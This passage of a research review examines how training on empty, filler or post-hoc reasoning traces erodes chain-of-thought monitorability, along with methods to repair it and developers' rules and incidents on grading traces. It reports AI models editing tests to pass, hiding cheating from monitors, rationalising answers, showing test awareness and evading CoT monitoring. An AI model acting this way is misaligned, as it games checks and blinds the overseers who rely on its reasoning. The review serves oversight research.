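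After training on short traces whose writer knew where to stop, the model often failed to stop when it had to find the answer itself. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other model. On the problems that both models answered, its accuracy was still 9.5 points lower.

A filter for early answers would catch only some of the harmful examples. Lee and colleagues split the traces written to fit a known answer by where the answer first appeared, and trained a model on each half. The model trained on the early half scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the one trained on the late half scored 86.2%. The late-half model still did worse than a model trained on traces for the same problems written without the answer, which scored 94.8%.

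Knowing the solution also makes a model express less doubt. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 100 problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, the model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" 182.5 times per response. With a full solution in the prompt, including the reasoning, it used them 8.8 times. Its responses were also much shorter, but the rate per token still fell by about two-thirds. When the prompt contained only the final solution, without the reasoning behind it, the count was 159.8.

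Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on unaided responses and to 20.2% after training on responses written with the full solution in view. The unaided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the others about 2,000, so this comparison can't show whether the larger drop came from the shorter length or from knowledge of the solution. Lee and colleagues' results with cut traces suggest that length isn't the main cause, though their traces probably differed less in length.

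Losing words that express uncertainty may matter more for monitoring than losing accuracy, because a model trained on confident reasoning written to fit known answers could state a guess as confidently as a proof.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning starts

Even without deliberate training on post-hoc traces, some models settle on an answer before they reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from given premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sports is plausible.

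Cox and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token before the reasoning and used the difference between the averages for "yes" and "no" answers to predict the final answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. Averaged over the five models, written reasoning raised accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points on logic and sports, and by about one point or less on the other two tasks. The predictions were weaker on the tasks where reasoning helped more, which fits the idea that the models work out more of the answer as they write on those tasks.

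Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model wrote, to push a correct answer towards the wrong one. This flipped answers more often than random directions of the same size in every case, most clearly in the two largest models. The comparison matters because at high strengths the random directions also flipped about half the answers, as guessing would. They also kept adding the direction while the model wrote its answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

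Some of the resulting traces look like textbook rationalisation. Pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reasoned correctly from there. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. However, much of the steered reasoning was bad in both ways. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, a language-model judge found 108 with traces that contained false claims and reached a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

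Replacing the reasoning trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading trace changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms. The models could answer these questions without reasoning but still followed reasoning that supported a different answer, so a model can settle on an answer early and still rely causally on its trace.

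*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) describes a similar pattern in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Mistral-7B strongly favoured one answer before reasoning, its traces tended to be shorter, to support that answer, and to include less reasoning that ruled out the others. These are correlations, and easy questions could produce some of them because they need less argument.

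Larger models sometimes rationalise in ordinary use too. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river is south of a place and whether that place is south of the river. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one. They counted a pair only if accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that topic. When asked about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their hemispheres for one question. For the reversed question, it reasoned that places so far apart can't meaningfully be south of each other.

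The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. All three models are now old. Arcuschin and colleagues don't claim to have settled the cause, because rewording a question could also lead a model to recall different facts. But they found the bias partly encoded in activations before the reasoning began.

Neither Cox and colleagues nor Arcuschin and colleagues tested which stage of training produces these early answers. Post-hoc examples are unlikely to be the only cause, because a version of Llama with no instruction training had a rate of 3.25% on the reversed questions, higher than the 2.09% of a related instruction-tuned model. Training for long reasoning may reduce the problem. When Cox and colleagues repeated their tests on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, they could predict its answers well only on the anachronisms task,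 and steering had almost no effect on any task.

### Do post-hoc traces teach post-hoc reasoning?

The main evidence that models learn to justify an answer they have already chosen is Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which training on answer-directed traces made a model state its answers earlier. This is a change in what the model writes, and it doesn't establish that the model has already settled on the answer when it starts to reason, or that the rest of its reasoning has no effect.

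The loss of accuracy also doesn't show whether the model still relies on its traces. Accuracy would fall if it did, because worse traces produce worse answers, but it would also fall if the model had stopped relying on them and had to answer hard problems directly. Comparing its accuracy with and without a trace would help distinguish these cases. A model that scores 79% with a trace and far less without one must still be benefiting from the trace.

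The older results are mixed. In *SCOTT*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models to give an explanation before answering, and later replaced half the tokens in each explanation at random. For a model trained on human explanations, accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by only 1.1 points, so its answers depended little on its explanations. Other models were trained on explanations from a larger model that had been given the correct answer. Wang and colleagues made some of these explanations fit the answer more closely by favouring words that were more probable under the larger model when it was given the correct answer than when it was given a wrong one. Models trained on these closer-fitting explanations were more sensitive to the token replacement.

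Tying the explanation more closely to a known answer therefore increased causal reliance, as expected from the earlier argument based on the training loss, but it did not necessarily increase faithfulness. The experiment also lacks the most important comparison for this question, because none of the fine-tuned models learned from explanations written without the answer.

Training on another model's traces doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces rely heavily on the traces they write themselves, and often change their answers while writing them. Instruction-tuned models changed their answers less often, and their traces often justified an answer they already favoured.

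Research still needs to test causal reliance on the chain of thought in two models that differ only in whether their training traces were written to reach a known answer. Lee and colleagues' two versions of Qwen3-8B would suit this test well. The post-hoc model organism described earlier doesn't fill the gap, because its test prompts still contained the correct answer.

Researchers could give both versions ordinary questions and try to predict the final answer from activations before the reasoning starts, as Cox and colleagues did. They could then plant errors in the traces by changing only a line of working, such as 17 × 4 = 68. They would leave any early statement of the answer alone, because the model could copy a changed answer. If the version trained on answer-directed traces kept its answer more often than the other, without correcting the error, then training on those traces would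 have taught it to reason post hoc.

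## Can further training restore the link?

Further training can make a model's traces more useful to a monitor, and it can make the model's answers depend more on those traces. Most available methods are designed to make traces more useful, which doesn't guarantee that answers will depend on them more.

### Does ordinary reinforcement learning help?

The easiest repair would be the RL that developers already run to improve performance. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tried this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They rewarded only correct answers and correct format, and measured g-mean² during training.

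Monitorability usually rose, mostly in the first 300 steps, though the gain depended on the training data. Over those steps, g-mean² rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, where a response has to meet stated constraints, but by only 0.06 with science questions. Both models scored highest when they were trained on a mixture of other subjects and then on instruction-following. Monitorability did not reliably improve when task performance did.

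The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. After training on mathematics, the DeepSeek model's average score was 0.39 with easy problems, 0.36 with medium ones and 0.21 with hard ones, which it had solved in at most half of 16 attempts. Xiong and colleagues suspect that hard problems produce too few correct answers for the model to learn consistent patterns of reasoning through RL. This complicates the repair, because easy questions are also the ones a model can most readily answer without its trace.

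A higher score also doesn't show that the answer depends more on the trace. The gains came with less varied responses and with more attention to the prompt from both the trace and the answer. Attention from the answer to the trace was often lower in the more monitorable models. Attention weights don't establish causes, but Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". A model could score well by mentioning a hint in its trace while taking its answer directly from the prompt. Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusions of traces and checked whether the answers changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, that measure rose and fell with g-mean² on most tasks, which is reassuring, but the relationship was less consistent for the DeepSeek model.

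All of this assumes that the reward matches what the developer wants. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted the task, such as rewarding programs only if they passed some but not all of the tests. By the end of training, the models misbehaved in 87% of responses on average, and a monitor reading the traces flagged 18% of those. On a task with a word limit, models wrote answers up to three times too long while reasoning in their traces about staying within the limit. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". RL can therefore produce stub traces even when the training data contains none.

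Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model what the reward favours. A second language model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs from the first run and writes a description of the reward. They then restart RL from the original model and put the description in the prompt for half of the attempts. They train the model as if the description had not been there, so that it learns to state the goal in its trace unprompted. The monitor then flagged about 85% of the misbehaviour, but it also raised more false alarms on models trained with a correct reward. The models still misbehaved in 79% of responses, so the method mainly improved detection. Because the second run starts from the original model, the method prevents stub traces instead of repairing a model that already writes them.

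### Rewarding traces that predict their own output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a separate training stage with no task reward and no monitor. For each prompt x, the model writes n responses, each with a trace z and an output o. Response i earns

r_i = (1 / |o_i|) × [log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) × Σ_k P(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The first logarithm measures how likely the output is after its own trace. The second measures how likely the same output is on average across all the traces for that prompt. A trace earns a positive reward if it makes its own output more predictable than the group of traces does. Apart from the adjustment for length, the average of this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output.

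Suppose a model writes four traces for a yes-or-no question, and the first response is the single token "yes". The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| The four traces | P(yes) after its own trace | P(yes) after the other three | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two argue for yes, two for no | 0.90 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| All are blank | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
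| They differ, but the model ignores them | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All argue for yes | 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The model learns nothing in training from a question on which every trace leads to the same output, so the last case isn't a fault in the model.

The zeros for blank and ignored traces are more of a problem for repairing stub training. If a model leaves every reasoning block empty, all its responses earn the same reward, so training has nothing to reinforce. A partly collapsed model is more promising. Suppose one of the four traces contains real reasoning that makes "yes" 90% likely, while the three blank ones leave it at 50%. Averaged over the model's possible answers, the real trace earns about 0.23 and a blank one about 0.02, so training would favour the reasoning.

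Anwar and colleagues add a cap on the reward within each group, so that the most informative quarter of traces earn no extra credit and training concentrates on the rest. When they optimised the plain average instead, monitorability was lower in every comparison.

Anwar and colleagues also limit how far the model may change the outputs that follow from a given trace. Without such a limit, the model could raise its reward by inventing a private code. Suppose it always cheated after writing a trace that looked honest, and always worked honestly after writing a trace about cheating. If the two cases were equally common, the mutual information would be one bit, the same as if the traces meant what they appeared to mean. To prevent this, they measure how far P(O | X, Z) has moved from the original model and penalise movement beyond a set budget. The reward acts only on the trace tokens and the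 penalty only on the output tokens, so the model can write different traces but is penalised for giving an existing trace a new meaning.

This safeguard has a drawback when the damage lies in P(O | X, Z). If filler training has taught a model to give the same answer whatever its trace contains, the penalty will tend to preserve that behavior. The method should therefore help more when training has removed or reduced the reasoning than when the answer doesn't depend on it.

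### Recovery after compression

The test most relevant to stub traces involves compression, in which developers train a model to reason more briefly to save money. Anwar and colleagues used RL to compress the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B. When all of the model's responses to a question were correct, those longer than the median received less reward. After 200 steps, the median trace on GPQA-Diamond fell from 881 tokens to 261.

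A language-model judge rated each trace from 0 to 4 on whether it contained the reasoning needed to reach the output, and on whether a person could follow it. The geometric mean of the two ratings, which the researchers use as their monitorability score, fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Their new training stage then raised it to 3.657, with a median length of 384 tokens:

share of the loss recovered = (3.657 − 3.480) / (3.794 − 3.480) ≈ 56%

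share of the token savings kept = (881 − 384) / (881 − 261) ≈ 80%

The unrounded figures are 56.3% and 80.2%. With the same settings, the model recovered 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 23.6% on AIME. Accuracy did not fall, and on GPQA-Diamond it rose from 44.3% to 46.6%, compared with 50.4% before compression.

Much of this recovery may reflect longer traces. Halfway through compression, the same model wrote a median of 367 tokens and scored 3.617. The repaired model wrote 17 tokens more and scored 0.04 higher. Undoing part of the compression would therefore probably produce most of the same improvement, although the repair needed no labels or new task reward.

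The judge's ratings also don't measure whether the answer depends on the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested that separately by sampling new continuations from successive points in each trace. They looked for stretches of reasoning that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such stretches appeared in 41.9% of traces before compression, 37.4% after it and 41.9% after the repair. Each figure is uncertain by about 7 points, so the apparent full recovery could be chance.

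Compression doesn't always cause damage that needs repair. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that it usually lowers faithfulness but leaves monitorability largely intact. The paper also finds that some methods cut traces by 40% to 65% with no loss of faithfulness. Unlike a stub, a short trace can still contain the steps that matter.

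Anwar and colleagues also applied the new training stage to two kinds of model that had learned to conceal misbehaviour in their reasoning traces. Monitors then caught a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour. The models also misbehaved less, so part of the improvement came from a change in behaviour rather than from more candid traces.

### Teaching a model to report what influenced it

Other methods train on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), the difference is often a cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer. The model answers with and without the cue, and a second model uses the trace written with the cue to predict the answer without it. Training favours traces that make this prediction correct, so a trace should attribute the answer to the cue if and only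 if the cue changed it. The method doesn't penalise the model for following the cue.

Before training, a monitor caught 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed GPT-OSS-120B's answer to questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The method helped much less with general questions about how the model would answer related problems, raising prediction accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, that gain came from more consistent answers, not better traces. The method also helped less with cues that argued against an answer. For Qwen3-235B, the monitor's score rose from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on cues favouring an answer.

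When a trace failed the prediction test, Hase and Potts usually had the model rewrite it to admit the cue's influence, then fine-tuned the model on the new version. This was about five times as efficient as RL alone. Post-hoc traces like these can evidently help a monitor if they disclose the real cause of the answer. But the model can learn to add the admission even if its answer still doesn't depend on anything in the trace.

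Fu and colleagues train on a wider range of changes to the prompt, including added facts, suggested answers, and pressure to underperform or deceive. They compare three methods:

- In SFT, a copy of the model receives private guidance to describe how the added material affected its answer, and the model learns from the resulting responses.
- In on-policy self-distillation, a copy with similar guidance scores the model's own traces token by token.
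- In RL, one judgement covers whether the output shows the behaviour that the change was meant to cause, and another covers whether the trace attributes that behaviour to the change. A response earns 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is, and earns nothing if neither is.

The experiments tested each method on three models with three monitors. A version of g-mean² that leaves out false alarms on unaltered prompts rose in all 27 combinations, by between 0.01 and 30.5 points out of 100. The largest gain was for Mistral Small 3.2 after RL, from 45.8 to 76.3. The more cautious version, based on the paper's lower bound, rose in 26 of the 27.

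One example prompt asks how to advertise a privacy app that secretly collects data. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B's trace rejected the deception, but its answer promoted the app as private anyway. After training, its traces connected the privacy claim with the pressure to win downloads, and every monitor flagged them, but the answer was as deceptive as before. The RL reward even encourages this kind of response, since a deceptive answer with an explanation of why scores 4 points, while an honest answer with no sign of the pressure scores 0. A developer would need to change the reward before using the method on a model for the public.

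### Making the answer depend on the trace

Causal reliance is the direct target of Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*. They replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject and let the model continue. The score for that step is

s = log P(answer | question, original trace) − log P(answer | question, altered trace)

where "answer" means the model's original answer. They discard examples with very low scores, where the model usually ignored the change, and very high ones, where the text was usually incoherent. They then fine-tune on the rest, applying the loss only to text after the replaced step. The model thus practises continuing from the altered step instead of recovering from it.

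Qwen3-8B's average score on GSM8K was 1.33 after LIFT, compared with 0.58 for a comparison model, meaning that altering a step typically made the original answer 3.8 times less likely rather than 1.8 times. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.45. The models also became more sensitive to having their traces cut short, which the training had not targeted. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B scored 41% on GSM8K against 50% for its comparison model, a gap too large for the error margins to explain.

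To protect accuracy, they append the correct answer to some of the altered traces. According to the earlier argument about the answer term, this should teach the model to ignore the alteration, and their results fit that prediction. When they gave the answers no weight, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K reached 3.14, but the model solved 39% of the problems. With the usual weight, it scored 1.33 and solved 87%.

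A higher score isn't always better, because a model that notices the irrelevant fact and recovers scores low. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models that are easier to derail.

### Could the traces only look informative?

Any of these methods may teach a model to satisfy the measure without making its reasoning more transparent. For mutual information, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, where the objective originated, shows where the gap lies. If Y is the behaviour that the monitor is looking for,

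I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The left side is the total information that the trace gives about the output. The right side splits this into information about the behaviour and information about everything else. A trace that listed a program's variable names could increase the second part without giving any sign that the program cheats.

A trace can also score well by copying the output in advance. The paper acknowledges this possibility but reports no cases of it. But this reward could favour text like the bare category names that Li and Debnath found in traces, because those names predict the output almost perfectly.

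Anwar and colleagues' main safeguards are limiting changes to what a trace leads to and keeping monitors out of training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. They also checked whether the repair made the model better at following instructions about its own trace. After adjusting for length, they found that GPT-OSS-120B complied 3.2% of the time at first, 6.1% after compression and between 6.0% and 7.0% after the repair. The repair therefore added little to the model's control over its trace, but it didn't remove the increase from compression.

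Fu and colleagues, like Hase and Potts, use a model's judgement of the traces to shape training, so their methods are more exposed to the objection. Both methods penalise false admissions, which stops a model from confessing every time. But Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to conceal their reasons, and they don't claim that their gains establish better faithfulness. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained with LIFT "could appear more faithful than it is".

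Yan and Hewitt checked the trained models' traces without a monitor by giving them to the original model and letting it write the output. On coding, traces from their description method made the original model misbehave 28 percentage points more often than traces from ordinary training did. On the word-limit task, the two kinds of traces had almost the same effect, because the ordinary traces already led to overlong answers by listing many topics to cover.

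### Would any of this repair a stub-trained model?

None of these studies tried to repair a model damaged by training on empty, filler or post-hoc traces. LIFT comes closest, because its comparison models had learned from 3,000 examples with only final answers. But Swaroop and colleagues applied LIFT to the original models, so they compared two kinds of training rather than using one to undo the other. They also caution that very short traces may give their scoring method no meaningful signal.

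Twist and colleagues' Qwen3-8B would make a good first test. After training on empty blocks, it still wrote traces for many GSM8K problems, so Anwar and colleagues' reward could reinforce some of that reasoning. It wrote none on chemistry, so a developer would first have to bring the traces back, for example by retraining with added traces or by starting each trace for the model.

A model that writes relevant traces but doesn't use them to reach its answers would be a harder case. LIFT at least gives such a model practice at following its trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also targets this problem, since it defines faithfulness as information travelling from the prompt through the trace to the answer. Researchers could test either approach by planting errors in the model's traces before and after the repair and checking whether more answers follow the errors afterward. They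 would use a kind of error that the training did not include.

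## Do developers' rules on training reasoning cover this case?

Avoiding stub training would be easier than repairing its effects, but leading developers' stated rules mainly concern whether a grader may score the trace during RL. SFT on stub traces involves no grader, so a developer could follow such a rule and still train on thousands of empty reasoning blocks.

### The argument for leaving traces alone

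The main evidence for these rules comes from OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an agent trained with RL to repair programs until all their tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted it as cheating if its solution failed once they restored the original tests. When the reward depended only on passing, the agent learned to cheat and wrote openly about it in its reasoning, and a monitor that read only this reasoning eventually caught nearly every case.

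The researchers then gave the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. The new agent solved more problems honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. Early in training, the extra pressure had only helped. Baker and colleagues could see when that changed because they had an independent measure of cheating, which developers usually lack.

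They therefore argue against strong optimisation pressure on the trace, even if that means a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, a sacrifice they call a monitorability tax. Developers can avoid some of this tax. For example, a developer who wants to show users tidy reasoning can have a second model summarise the trace instead of training the first to write neatly.

Baker and colleagues are much less definite about SFT. They call its effect on monitorability unclear, and suggest that it could introduce reasoning traces that are harder to monitor, which later RL could reinforce.

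Korbak and colleagues made broader recommendations in July 2025. They asked developers to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results and their limitations in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint, or accept a small fall if alignment improved dramatically.

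Their list of threats to monitorability doesn't mention stub traces in SFT. But their recommendations apply to the measured result regardless of the type of training, so they would cover this case if developers run the evaluations after both SFT and RL.

### What the companies have said

OpenAI has said that it won't apply optimisation pressure directly to traces, and in an April 2026 post it describes the aim as avoiding strong direct pressure. Taken literally, the first statement would rule out SFT on any trace, even a good one, because the trace term in the loss is direct pressure. OpenAI probably doesn't mean it that way. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), OpenAI is known to sometimes use SFT on the outputs of earlier models.

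The industry's shared guidance is also hard to apply to stubs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else being equal, not to train traces to "look nice". This advice isn't limited to RL, so it could cover post-hoc traces that someone has polished, but it doesn't obviously cover a blank block or a row of dots.

Preserving monitorable reasoning traces has been a less settled aim at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that the company's risk report relies little on such traces and that preserving them was not a top priority. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), discusses the effect of training on traces, again for RL. Neither source shows whether Anthropic or Google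 has a separate rule for SFT data.

The table compares five training practices with a rule that forbids graders from scoring traces.

| Practice | Does a grader score the trace? | How training affects the trace |
|---|---|---|
| RL with a trace monitor in the reward | Yes | Directly |
| RL that grades only the output | No | Through the output's reward |
| SFT on empty, templated or post-hoc traces | No | Directly |
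| SFT on filler, with the trace masked | No | Indirectly, while teaching the model to answer without it |
| SFT on an earlier model's traces | No | Directly |

The rule forbids only the first practice, and it leaves a gap even within RL. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that grading only outputs can make reasoning traces less revealing.

### What the accidents suggest about dose

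OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken the rule by accident, which gives some evidence about how much traces can be graded before they become less useful for monitoring. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read the traces in some of its RL runs. It found the problem by scanning past runs with a system it had built to detect such training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used on 1.5% of the trajectories (the model's complete attempts at tasks).

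OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely. Showing graders the trace had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Retraining GPT-5.4 Instant did not change its monitorability score, but OpenAI did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, various amounts of RL did not change several properties of the traces. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

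Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that these tests could miss a small, selective effect. For example, a model might mention a power-seeking goal in one of every thousand graded trajectories, and the grader might lower the score only in those trajectories. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, leaving its monitorability score unchanged. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that something like this happened.

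A small percentage can also be a large amount of training. The review guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. OpenAI's comparisons could not exclude the possibility that seeing the trace changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time, which would give

0.01 × 0.015 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

That could still be more RL than in almost any published study of how quickly monitorability declines.

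Anthropic's exposure was wider. A technical error let the reward function read the traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's traces, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

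Redwood Research credits Anthropic with reporting the errors openly but considers its processes inadequate. It argues that someone who read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8% of samples, so the chance that 100 samples would include at least one exposed trace is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For an error affecting 0.01% of samples, the chance would be only about 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

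Heavier exposure can do measurable damage. In a small Google training run that Cheng quotes, not part of any production model, the share of reward hacks (cheats that earn reward without doing the task) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the traces, the amount of text about hacking stayed roughly constant.

So the percentage of exposed episodes is a poor guide by itself to the damage, which also depends on how much the exposed reasoning changes the grader's scores and how long the training lasts.

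### Why these doses don't carry over to stubs

In RL, as the earlier formula showed, the reward scales the push on the trace. If a grader can see the traces but gives the same scores it would have given without them, seeing them adds no pressure, so an accidental exposure may have no effect. In SFT with an unmasked trace, no reward scales the push down. Every example makes its own trace more likely, even if the model would almost never have written it. Twist and colleagues' Qwen3-8B lost most of its chemistry traces this way within one pass through the data. Neither OpenAI's 1.5% nor the chemistry result shows whether a training mixture with 1.5% stubs is safe.

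The two kinds of training also reward different things. A grader that penalizes admissions of cheating rewards the model for leaving them out, and the rest of the trace can stay informative. Training on empty blocks rewards leaving out everything, and training on irrelevant filler rewards answering without regard to the text. Selective omission is probably harder to notice than blank traces, which a developer can count, because a trace that omits an admission looks the same as one from honest work.

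Both of Redwood's reviews identify SFT as a possible cause of less monitorable traces. In its review of OpenAI's incident, Redwood warns that later models could inherit such traces by training on earlier models' outputs, and considers it very plausible that this matters more than the accidental grading did. A reader suggested in a reply that SFT could teach a model to keep its traces presentable even if the source model was easy to monitor, but guessed that this matters little if SFT comes before RL. A company that fine-tunes a finished reasoning model does SFT after RL.

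The review of Anthropic's incidents comes even closer to stub training. One of its authors guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that accidental grading isn't the main reason. He thinks reasoning in the output has probably exposed the models' reasoning to optimisation. He also finds it plausible that Anthropic's early SFT data contains examples where a model has clearly reasoned without writing it in the trace, and that this habit spreads. He has not seen that data, but if he is right, fixing every grader might not solve the problem.

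In November 2026, OpenAI reported that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning traces. This is the closest evidence on synthetic data from a leading developer, but control is only a proxy for monitorability, and the finding isn't specific to stub reasoning.

### What the latest system cards report

Leading developers may already be seeing stub-like traces in their own models. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's CoT is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the gap comes from shorter traces that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and Astra writes empty or nearly empty traces more often. In several test environments, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares longer traces of similar length from the two models.

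In two environments it doesn't close. One tests whether an opinion in a health question influences the answer. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the trace gives what looks like an independent reason for them. Astra's final answers cite the opinion more often than Sol's do, so a monitor that sees only answers and actions does better with Astra in that environment. Across all the environments, though, a monitor that reads everything generally does worse with Astra.

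Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about the trace 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except a trivia question, and Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. That question needed little reasoning, however, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

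OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of traces was involved, and is still investigating why control rose. Control rose during Astra's RL, whereas OpenAI's earlier study found that RL reduced it. As control rose, Astra also got better at solving tasks without written reasoning. This shows that traces can become shorter and less informative in a model whose developer believes it kept the rule on grading, though it doesn't implicate SFT.

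Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported them, then released Astra because it had respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. Korbak and colleagues' recommendations allow for that kind of judgement, but the decision then depends on the alignment tests. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's traces showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI left out the cases where either model showed such awareness. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

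OpenAI has also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is, but planned to share more in the following months. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evades CoT monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

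### What a rule for stub training could require

Existing proposals, though written for other problems, contain most of what such a rule would need. Redwood's audit would be easy to apply here. Someone could read 100 random SFT examples after the chat template has formatted them, with the loss mask marked, and see what the model will learn to write in its reasoning block. An audit of grader inputs would miss these examples.

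Korbak and colleagues' list of evaluations fits the three harms well. It includes tests of causal reliance and direct tests of how well monitors catch misbehaviour. Together with a count of valid traces, these would show whether SFT had removed the reasoning or made it irrelevant. If the scores fell, the developer could return to the pre-SFT checkpoint or try Anwar and colleagues' approach of training for monitorability.

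A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the stubs from the effect of everything else in the training data. OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5.4 Instant suggests a better design, in which a developer trains the model twice, once with the suspect examples and once without, and compares the scores. This would be expensive for a leading model but cheap for the small LoRA runs that many companies use.

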